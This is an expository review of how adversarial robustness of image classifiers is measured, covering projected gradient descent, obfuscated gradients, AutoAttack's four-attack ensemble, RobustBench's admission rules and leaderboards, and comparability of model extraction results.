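# Shared benchmarks and reference implementations for adversarial robustness and model extraction research

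## What a robustness result states, and what makes two results comparable

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to give correct answers on inputs altered to make it fail. Researchers study it mostly on image classifiers, which are programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Attacks are procedures for finding such alterations, and defences are ways of training or modifying a model to resist them. More than 3,000 papers on the subject existed when *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of defences, and readers often could not tell which defences improved robustness and which only made the usual attacks fail.

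Shared benchmarks are tests with fixed data and fixed attacks. Reference implementations are published code that researchers run instead of writing their own. Both are meant to make results comparable across papers, but whether two results can be compared depends on what each result measures.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each label and returns the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed by a small amount so that the classifier gets it wrong. Given an image x with correct label y and pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the attacker looks for a small perturbation δ such that x + δ is still a valid image and the classifier gives it a label other than y.

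The size of a perturbation is usually measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm the attacker may use. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the most common choice is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change every value by up to 8. Croce and colleagues use only budgets that should leave the true label unchanged, and they acknowledge that withstanding such small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

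Norm and budget are part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may do and wants. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) takes this to include the architecture, the weights and the defence, but not the random numbers that a randomised defence will draw at test time. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only with one chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, so resisting untargeted attacks is the stronger claim for a defence. Athalye and colleagues still used targeted attacks on ImageNet, a set of photographs with a thousand classes, because an untargeted attack there could succeed by making the model mistake a German shepherd for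 a Doberman, which means little.

### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. For a classifier f and n test images xᵢ with labels yᵢ:

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) × the number of i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the accuracy on unchanged inputs, because the allowed perturbations include leaving the image unchanged. Robust accuracy at ε can also be defined as the fraction of images for which the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label is larger than ε. It is therefore a curve that never rises as ε grows, and a single published figure is one point on that curve.

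Nobody can try every perturbation, and testing a sample cannot prove that a network is robust. Exact methods instead use the structure of the network. A ReLU neuron, the most common kind in this literature, passes on its input when that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between these two states, the whole network is linear and easy to check. An exact verifier therefore works through the possible patterns of on and off neurons, discarding those it can rule out early. According to *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the maximum number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Better search does not remove the problem in general, because verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, a result that *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) credits to Katz and colleagues. This means that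 no known algorithm solves all cases in a time that grows only polynomially with their size.

Researchers publish an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. An attack that finds an adversarial example for an image proves that the model is not robust there, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. If an attack succeeds on a share E of the test inputs, then at most 1 − E of them are robust, as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) states.

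Certified methods prove, image by image, that no allowed perturbation changes the model's answer. Many solve a simpler, conservative version of the exact problem, so they can fail to certify images on which the model is in fact robust, as *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) notes. The share of certified images is therefore a lower bound on the share for which the model is robust. Another method, randomised smoothing, has the model classify many copies of the image with random noise added and takes a majority vote. If the winning label leads by enough, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 length can change the winning label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) used this method to reach 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet for perturbations with ℓ2 length below 127/255.

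Occasionally the upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy nearly meet. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a model trained with certification in mind on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The certificate guaranteed robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and the attacks reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points. For most models the gap is wide, and most published figures are upper bounds with no accompanying lower bound.

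Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, so a weak attack can make the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 defence that kept 89.48% accuracy under one gradient-based attack and 0.00% under two others. The paper that proposed the defence had reported 31.4%. All of these are valid upper bounds, but only the lowest is useful. Across 49 models from published defences, AutoAttack, their combination of four attacks, gave a lower figure than the original paper for all but one model, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. A correctly coded attack cannot make a model look less robust than it is, because each success produces an altered image that proves the model can be fooled.

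### Projected gradient descent and obfuscated gradients

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the common yardstick. It relies on the loss, the number that is high when a model is wrong and that training drives down. The attacker drives it up, changing the image while the model stays fixed:

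1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each.
3. Take a step that raises the loss. Under ℓ∞, this means moving every pixel value up or down by the same amount α, according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If the result lies outside the budget or the valid pixel range, move it back to the nearest allowed point. This is the projection.
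5. Repeat for a set number of steps, and possibly restart from other random points.

Each step of projected gradient descent (PGD) is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection, α is the step size and L is the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack, takes a single such step that uses the whole budget. On one CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy, Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

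They had trained that network on adversarial examples that PGD generated afresh throughout training, a defence known as adversarial training. They had also run PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up well for their own network. Croce and Hein's four attacks reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model from the same work to 44.04%. The conjecture fails badly for models whose gradients carry no useful information.

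Gradient obfuscation occurs when following the gradient does not raise the loss, so PGD stalls although adversarial examples exist. Athalye and colleagues distinguish shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because the defence contains a non-differentiable or numerically unstable operation; stochastic gradients, which vary because the defence makes random choices; and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. Obfuscation can happen by accident. Croce and Hein examined a model whose logits were so large that the gradient of the usual loss rounded to zero at almost every pixel. Dividing all logits by a constant made PGD work again without changing any of the model's decisions. Symptoms of obfuscation include one-step attacks succeeding more often than many-step ones, black-box attacks succeeding more often than white-box ones, random sampling finding adversarial examples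 that gradient attacks miss, and accuracy staying above zero even when the perturbation budget is unlimited. Nine defences at the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly.

### What has to match

Two robustness figures are comparable only if they agree on the following points, or if someone has shown that the difference does not matter.

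- Data. The dataset has to be the same, and preferably the test images too. Many evaluations use a subset to save time. With 1,000 images and a result near 70%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the margin between many neighbouring defences.
- Norm and budget. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network keeps 49.42% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 18.23% at 16/255. The order of models can change as well. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, compared 20 CIFAR-10 models and found that 17 of them moved by at least five places under ℓ2 when the budget moved away from the customary value. Even the pixel scale matters, because a radius on a scale from −1 to 1 is worth half as much on a scale from 0 to 1.
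- Access. Mądry and colleagues ran the same seven-step PGD against the same network in three ways. With white-box access it left 50.0% accuracy. When the attacker prepared the images on a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%, and when that copy had seen only unaltered images in training it was 86.0%, barely below the clean figure.
- Attack strength. Steps, restarts and the choice of loss all count. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' network went from 93.2% under 40 steps and one start to 89.3% under 100 steps and 20 restarts. Using the same standard attack on both models helps only in part: as Scionis and colleagues point out, a high score under a fixed set of attacks may come from a strong defence or from attacks that happen to suit it badly, and the score alone does not show which.
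- Compute. A step of PGD costs one forward and one backward pass through the model, and counting passes gives a common unit. Some attacks restart internally or search for good settings, so an equal number of nominal steps can hide very unequal effort. For this reason Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, put a cap on the total number of passes when they compared attacks.
- Code. Two programs with the same attack's name on them may behave differently. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, scored attacks by how close they come to the best result of all attacks tested, and the same attack on CIFAR-10 scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

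Two robustness results on ImageNet can have nearly the same percentage and still not be comparable. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports 71.1% certified accuracy, using randomised smoothing, for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on 1,000 images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy after AutoAttack, for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 on 5,000 images. The true robust accuracy is therefore at least about 71% in the first case and at most about 71% in the second, against different perturbations.

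Each budget also allows perturbations that the other forbids. Wang and colleagues let an attacker change every value by 4/255, which on a 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. That is twelve times the 0.5 that Carlini and colleagues allow. But an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can change a single pixel value by 32 times as much as Wang and colleagues allow. We can't rank the two models from these figures.

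### Model extraction

Results on model extraction, also called model stealing, raise the same problem. In this attack, the attacker sends inputs to a target model, records its answers and trains a substitute model on them to copy the target. Suppose one paper reports a figure of 90% for its substitute and another reports 80%. The comparison means little until the reader knows which test inputs each paper used, how many queries the attacker could send (the query budget), whether the target returned full scores or only a label, what data and models the attacker started with, and whether the figure measures agreement with the target (fidelity) or correct answers. An adversarial attack gives an upper bound on how robust a model is, whereas an extraction attack gives a lower bound on how much an attacker can copy. A more skilful attacker may copy more, so a defence tested only against weak extraction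 attacks will look better than it is.

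## How AutoAttack measures robust accuracy

A weak attack inflates robust accuracy, so researchers comparing defences need to test them all with the same attack, one that is strong on most models. They usually choose AutoAttack. Croce and Hein built it after finding that many inflated results came from running PGD alone, with a poorly chosen step size or an unsuitable loss. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so the user supplies only the model, the test images, the norm and the perturbation budget. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

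### Four attacks in sequence

AutoAttack first sets aside the images that the model already gets wrong. It then runs four attacks on the rest, always in this order:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss makes one run of 100 steps and accepts any wrong label.
2. Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss makes nine runs of 100 steps, each steering towards a different wrong label.
3. Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) also makes nine runs of 100 steps, looking for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
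4. Square Attack sends the model up to 5,000 altered versions of the image and uses only the scores that come back.

Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks found no adversarial example. One adversarial example is enough to count an image as not robust, so attacking it again would take time without changing the score. The order of the attacks therefore mainly affects the running time, because the fast first attack removes most of the easy images before the slow last one begins.

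This also means that robust models take much longer to test than weak ones. On 13 models under the ℓ∞ norm, Scionis and colleagues measured averages of 192 to 6,691 forward and backward passes per image. For the same reason, the accuracy logged after the third stage, FAB, is what remains after three attacks, so it is a poor measure of FAB's strength by itself. To measure that, the user has to run FAB on the full test set, which the code offers as a separate mode.

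### The automatic step size

Ordinary PGD uses one step size throughout, and the best value differs from model to model. Auto-PGD starts with large steps to explore the whole allowed region and shortens them when progress stalls. The first step size is 2ε, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. With a budget of ε = 8/255, that is 16/255.

The attack reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

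- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far. Each update also carries over part of the previous movement, a technique called momentum. Under ℓ∞, with step size α and projection Π as before:

u = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

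xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + 0.75 · (u − xₜ) + 0.25 · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁))

All these numbers are fixed, so the only free choice is the number of steps. The checkpoints scale with that number, and in a 40-step run the first one comes at step 9. A short run therefore stops exploring sooner than a long one, so its steps differ from the opening steps of a long run. Some published copies of Auto-PGD get parts of the procedure wrong.

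Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, giving each attack the same number of steps and restarts. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy loss and on 35 with the DLR loss. The comparison is demanding because the best version of PGD varied from model to model, so a tester would have had to try all six. Auto-PGD lost mainly on models with obfuscated gradients, where PGD worked best with the largest step size, probably because such long steps make it a random search with some guidance.

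### Why AutoAttack uses two losses

Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy loss in training. This loss equals −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The model computes probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, which makes the loss sensitive to the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the model's decisions unchanged but makes its probabilities far more extreme.

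If an image has logits 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the first label is correct, the probabilities are about 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The weight is p − 1 for the correct label, here −0.138, and p for each wrong label, where p is that label's probability. These weights are large enough for PGD to use.

Multiplying the logits by ten gives 50, 30, 10 and 0. The probability of the correct label rises to 0.999999998, and its weight shrinks to about −0.000000002. The logits now respond ten times as strongly to each pixel, but the gradient is still millions of times smaller than before. In exact arithmetic this would do no harm under ℓ∞, where the attack uses only the sign of each entry. But computers usually store these values in single precision, which rounds this probability to exactly 1 and the weight to 0. Once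 the gaps between logits reach roughly 90, the weights of the wrong labels also round to 0, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss to avoid this. If z_y is the logit of the correct label and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ are the logits in descending order, then:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

For the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0 this gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. For 50, 30, 10 and 0 it gives −(50 − 30)/(50 − 10), which is also −0.5. The scale cancels out, so the loss and its gradient with respect to the image are the same for both versions of the model. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive once a wrong label has the highest logit. The attacker maximises the loss, which moves the highest wrong logit towards the correct one.

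The model whose oversized logits stalled PGD in Croce and Hein's tests has a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was 79.67% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which would suggest an almost perfect defence, but only 41.16% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

### Is the DLR stage targeted?

Descriptions of AutoAttack differ on whether its DLR and FAB attacks are targeted. In the standard version they are, and both Croce and Hein's paper and the documentation of their code, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), specify nine target labels. The disagreement probably dates from August 2020, when Croce and Hein replaced the untargeted forms of both attacks with targeted ones. The summary at the top of the documentation still names the two attacks without the word "targeted". Two other versions of the software still use untargeted DLR. One is for randomised defences and averages 20 gradients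 at every step. The other, AutoAttack+, runs both the targeted and untargeted forms and takes more computation.

The targeted stage needs a slightly different formula. For a target label with logit z_t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The new denominator prevents the loss from becoming constant when the target is the third-ranked label. In that case, the original denominator would equal the numerator as long as the model was right, so the loss would stay at −1 whatever the attacker did. With the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the second label as target, the new formula gives −2/4.5, or about −0.44, and multiplying the logits by ten again leaves the loss unchanged.

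The targeted attack aims at one wrong label at a time, but any wrong label counts as a success. Its nine targets are the wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image, which means every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. Croce and Hein compared it with untargeted DLR from five random starts on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The targeted attack left lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. One CIFAR-10 model had 48.41% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. On MNIST the untargeted attack usually did better, but Square Attack was stronger than either.

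### FAB and Square Attack

While Auto-PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed budget, FAB searches for the misclassified image closest to the original, and the original fails the test if the distance between them is within the budget. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the correct label and the target label as flat and computes the nearest point on it. It then moves towards that point, with a pull back towards the original image, and stores the closest misclassified image so far. The untargeted form needs the gradients of all logits at every step, which becomes prohibitive with a thousand labels, while the targeted form needs only one boundary at a time.

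FAB uses the gradients of the logits, so it avoids the rounding problem of cross-entropy. On the model with oversized logits, it reduced robust accuracy to 40.73%, the lowest of any single attack. It still fails when those gradients are useless.

Square Attack needs no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random, keeps a change if it moves the model's scores closer to a misclassification, and uses smaller squares as the search goes on. It was the most effective of the four attacks on one CIFAR-10 defence that makes the model's output jump abruptly as the input changes. Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%, while the two Auto-PGD attacks reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34% and FAB found no adversarial examples. The four together reduced it to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% reported in the defence's paper. Even 18.50% was well above the true value. When Croce and Hein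 gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, robust accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

### Worst-case and average scoring

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. Suppose attack A breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten, and attack B breaks images 3 to 6. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy. Together they break images 1 to 6, so the worst-case score is 40%, and at most that share of the images is robust. The average over the two attacks is 60%, and adding a third attack that breaks nothing would raise it to 73%, although the model is just as vulnerable.

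In a 2019 critique of DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, Nicholas Carlini objected that it scored each defence by its average over a set of attacks. A real attacker can try several attacks and needs only one to work, so averaging raises a defence's score for resisting attacks that nobody would choose.

Averaging can also rank defences in the wrong order, as some of Croce and Hein's figures show. One CIFAR-10 defence had accuracies of 69.62%, 29.73%, 29.10% and 66.77% under the four attacks, an average of 48.8%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had accuracies between 44.28% and 53.10%, an average of 46.7%, so it would rank lower. Under worst-case scoring, the first defence has 26.93% and Mądry and colleagues' network has 44.04%. The first defence's 26.93% is lower than its accuracy under any single attack because the attacks broke partly different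 images.

Every attack in the ensemble performs poorly on some models, but some fall much further short than others. Croce and Hein compared each attack with the best attack on each of 49 models. The largest gap was 89 percentage points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB, and less than 12 for Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss.

### Shortened protocols

A full run takes a lot of compute, so researchers often run a reduced version. *Less is More* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each stage contributes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the ℓ∞ results for a standard robust network and a network that relies on obfuscated gradients. Success is the share of images for which the attacks up to that stage have found an adversarial example, and compute is measured as the average number of passes per image.

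| Attacks run so far | Standard robust network: success | Cost | Obfuscated gradients: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 65.6% | 142 |
| + Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 76.7% | 610 |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 76.7% | 1,210 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.3% | 1,766 |

On the standard network, the last two attacks found nothing new and raised the running time from about 9 minutes to 41. Two other standard networks gave almost the same results. Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra running time is hard to justify for models without obfuscated gradients. But a tester often doesn't know in advance whether a new defence obfuscates its gradients. On the network with obfuscated gradients, dropping Square Attack would have hidden almost ten percentage points of vulnerability. AutoAttack's code now includes automatic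 warnings for some such cases.

Shortening the test can shift the scores. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026), Wang replaced the final layer of existing robust models with one that compares distances between feature vectors. To save computing time, Wang tested on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images, ran 40 attack steps instead of 100 and left out FAB. The resulting scores, including those for the unmodified models, were about 0.5% higher than those on the public RobustBench leaderboard.

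Wang did not measure how much each shortcut contributed. Fewer steps and fewer attacks tend to raise the score, while a smaller sample can raise or lower it. For a model with 70% robust accuracy, choosing 2,500 of the 10,000 test images at random gives a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points relative to the full set, so the choice of images alone could account for a half-point difference.

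Wang argues that comparisons within the paper remain fair because every model faced the same settings. That is reasonable if the shortened attack misses about as many adversarial examples on each model, but this is uncertain here. Wang acknowledges that the new layer obfuscates gradients and therefore added attacks prepared on the original classifier and on a smoother version of the new one. The reported improvements range from 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points. The larger ones are well above the change in measured accuracy caused by shortening the attack, but the smallest, from 42.7% to 43.1% on CIFAR-100, is not. None of these figures is directly comparable with a full AutoAttack result.

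### Minimum-norm attack ensembles

In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues proposed a larger change, which was to stop testing at a single budget, mainly because their comparison of CIFAR-10 models showed that the ranking of models changes with the budget. They also object that AutoAttack doesn't indicate how much lower a better attack could push the score, and that its user can't trade computation against accuracy.

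Their alternative uses minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. These attacks produce a distance for each image, and one set of distances gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. Each distance is never smaller than the true minimum, so the curve, like AutoAttack's figure, is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

To build the ensembles, Scionis and colleagues started from seven attack algorithms, including a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. A program then divided a fixed number of passes among them, repeatedly choosing the increase that brought the largest improvement per added pass. The program used 17 models, and the researchers tested the ensembles on 13 others. They measured how close each ensemble came to the best result of the whole pool over the entire curve. AutoAttack returns no distances, so they ran it at ten budgets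 per model and drew straight lines between the results.

The table compares the largest ensemble, with 12,000 passes per image, with AutoAttack on the 13 test models.

| Norm | At least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at the standard budget | Average difference in measured robust accuracy at the standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
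| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The new ensembles improve most clearly on AutoAttack under ℓ2, where the ensemble lowered robust accuracy on one ImageNet model to 15.5%, further than AutoAttack's 20.3%. Under ℓ∞, the norm that most papers use, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the standard budget. The whole-curve results also give the new ensembles a built-in advantage, because they are compared with the best result from the same pool that the program used to assemble them.

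The ensembles use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image, depending on the version. AutoAttack needed at most about 7,000 on the test models, and far fewer on weak ones, but each AutoAttack run covers only one perturbation budget. Building the ensembles also required running every attack in the pool on the reference models.

Testers can avoid some of this computation by starting with the smallest ensemble. If a new defence already has a lower curve after 4,000 passes than an established one has after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues would reject it, since further passes can only lower its curve. This settles the comparison for their ensemble but doesn't prove that the new defence is weaker, because the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a different attack might lower it.

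The pool contains only gradient-based white-box attacks, so the new ensembles lack a black-box attack like the one in AutoAttack that exposed the defence with abrupt jumps. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool cannot faithfully test defences with obfuscated gradients, and they suggest adding black-box attacks.

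## How RobustBench admits, ranks and shares models

AutoAttack gives a score for one model. Comparing many defences also requires choosing the models and the budget, running the test the same way each time, and publishing the results where others can correct them. Croce and colleagues do this on the RobustBench website, which grew out of a simpler leaderboard of AutoAttack results. They also maintain a model zoo, a code library for downloading most of the ranked models.

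### Earlier leaderboards

Several earlier projects had tried to track progress. The NeurIPS machine learning conference hosted robustness competitions in 2017 and 2018, but each had a deadline, so the results show only which defences were best at that time. The RobustML website collected the claims made for published defences and the attacks that outsiders had tried on them. It had no standard attack, so it relied on volunteers to test each defence, and it had too few of them.

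The RayS leaderboard did have a standard attack. RayS uses only the label that a model returns, not its scores or gradients, which makes adversarial examples harder to find. According to Croce and colleagues, the leaderboard's robustness figures tended to be too high, even compared with those in the defences' own papers. DEEPSEC averaged over attacks, and Carlini's critique also objected that it used excessively large perturbations and tested defences under threat models they had not trained for.

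### Datasets, norms and budgets

RobustBench has four leaderboards for adversarial perturbations: CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, CIFAR-100 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Croce and colleagues took these budgets from earlier papers. Separate leaderboards cover common corruptions such as fog and blur, which involve no attacker. Their score is an average over corruption types and severities.

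A fixed budget prevents researchers from choosing one that suits their own defence. Seven entries on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard deviate slightly, using a budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255), and RobustBench marks each with a footnote.

The CIFAR scores come from all 10,000 test images and the ImageNet scores from 5,000 images. In the documentation by Croce and colleagues, the two best ImageNet models have robust accuracies of 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images.

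### The three admission rules

Croce and colleagues accept a model only if it has generally non-zero gradients, gives the same output every time for the same image, and runs no optimisation loop while classifying. Models that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without being much more robust.

The rule on gradients excludes defences that round pixel values to a few levels before classification. A small change in a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. Black-box attacks still work but are generally weaker. An attacker can also write a substitute gradient, but it is specific to one defence and so hard to turn into a standard test. Croce and colleagues knew of no defence that had reached competitive robustness through zero gradients alone, so the rule probably excludes few useful defences.

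Randomised models may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so robust accuracy needs a different definition for them. Randomness also makes gradient estimates noisy. Attackers usually average over many runs to compensate, but this is not always enough. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) describes a defence with random components whose CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 62% to 11% under attacks adapted to it. RobustBench's rule against randomised models does exclude some defences with merit, such as randomised smoothing, which depends on random noise and comes with a proof of robustness.

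The ban on optimisation loops applies to defences that run an iterative search on each image, for example to remove a suspected perturbation before classifying the image. To compute the gradient, an attacker has to work back through every step of that search, which is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation. Attacks on these defences usually combine several hand-made loss functions.

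Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard. They preferred reliable scores for fewer kinds of defence to a leaderboard that accepts every kind, and they intend to lift a rule once a reliable standard test exists for the models it excludes. AutoAttack's code warns users when a model appears to break a rule.

RobustBench accepts deterministic models with certificates. One CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

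### Re-evaluation and the best known score

A new entry needs a public paper and the trained model, which its authors may share privately. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on the model themselves. They also temporarily accept some entries without the model if the authors have run AutoAttack, but they mark these entries as unverified and may later remove them.

Each model's file can also record the robust accuracy reported in its paper. For one 2020 model, the documentation by Croce and colleagues gives a reported figure of 58% and an AutoAttack figure of 53.42%. Four other defences have robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.35%, although two of them appeared at major conferences.

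AutoAttack's figure isn't final. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard has a second column for the best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation. The ranking follows this column. For most models the two figures are equal or differ by a few hundredths of a percentage point, but some entries moved a long way:

- The defence with abrupt jumps in its output, which had 18.50% under AutoAttack, has a best known accuracy of 7.40%. Croce and colleagues obtained this by running Square Attack with 30 restarts.
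- A 2021 defence that adds a differential-equation block to an existing robust network fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. The stronger attack prepared adversarial examples on the original network and transferred them to the modified one.

After the first of these cases, Croce and colleagues added an automatic warning to AutoAttack. It appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Such a drop is a symptom of obfuscated gradients, and the leaderboard flags entries that show it, including both of these defences, as potentially unreliable.

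The warning can miss a problem, as the entries for MeanSparse show. MeanSparse, an operator added to a network after training, blocks small variations around the average value of the network's internal features. This leaves the attacker less to exploit but also interferes with gradients. A later attack on these models used Auto-PGD with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which keeps the operator when computing the model's answer but replaces it with a smoother approximation when computing the gradient. The table compares three MeanSparse models on the RobustBench leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the models they were built on.

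| Dataset and original network | Original: best known | With MeanSparse: AutoAttack | With MeanSparse: best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to add between one and two points. Under the stronger attack, every modified model scores below its original, yet the leaderboard flags none of the three as potentially unreliable. The lower scores don't prove that MeanSparse makes models less robust, because all the figures are upper bounds and the originals may not have been attacked as hard.

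### The top CIFAR-10 score

At the end of 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 65.87% for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. The table shows the highest "best known" robust accuracy since then, using the publication dates on the current leaderboard. The numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and width.

| Published | Network | Additional training images | Best known robust accuracy |
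|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Yes, number not listed | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Yes, number not listed | 66.56% |
| ICML 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 70.69% |
| BMVC 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 71.07% |
| ICML 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% |

The score rose by about seven points from 2021 to 2024, and much of that rise coincided with the use of more synthetic training data. A reader could miss this because the column for extra data shows a cross for models trained on synthetic images. The leading model used 300 million of them, but this is mentioned only in a footnote.

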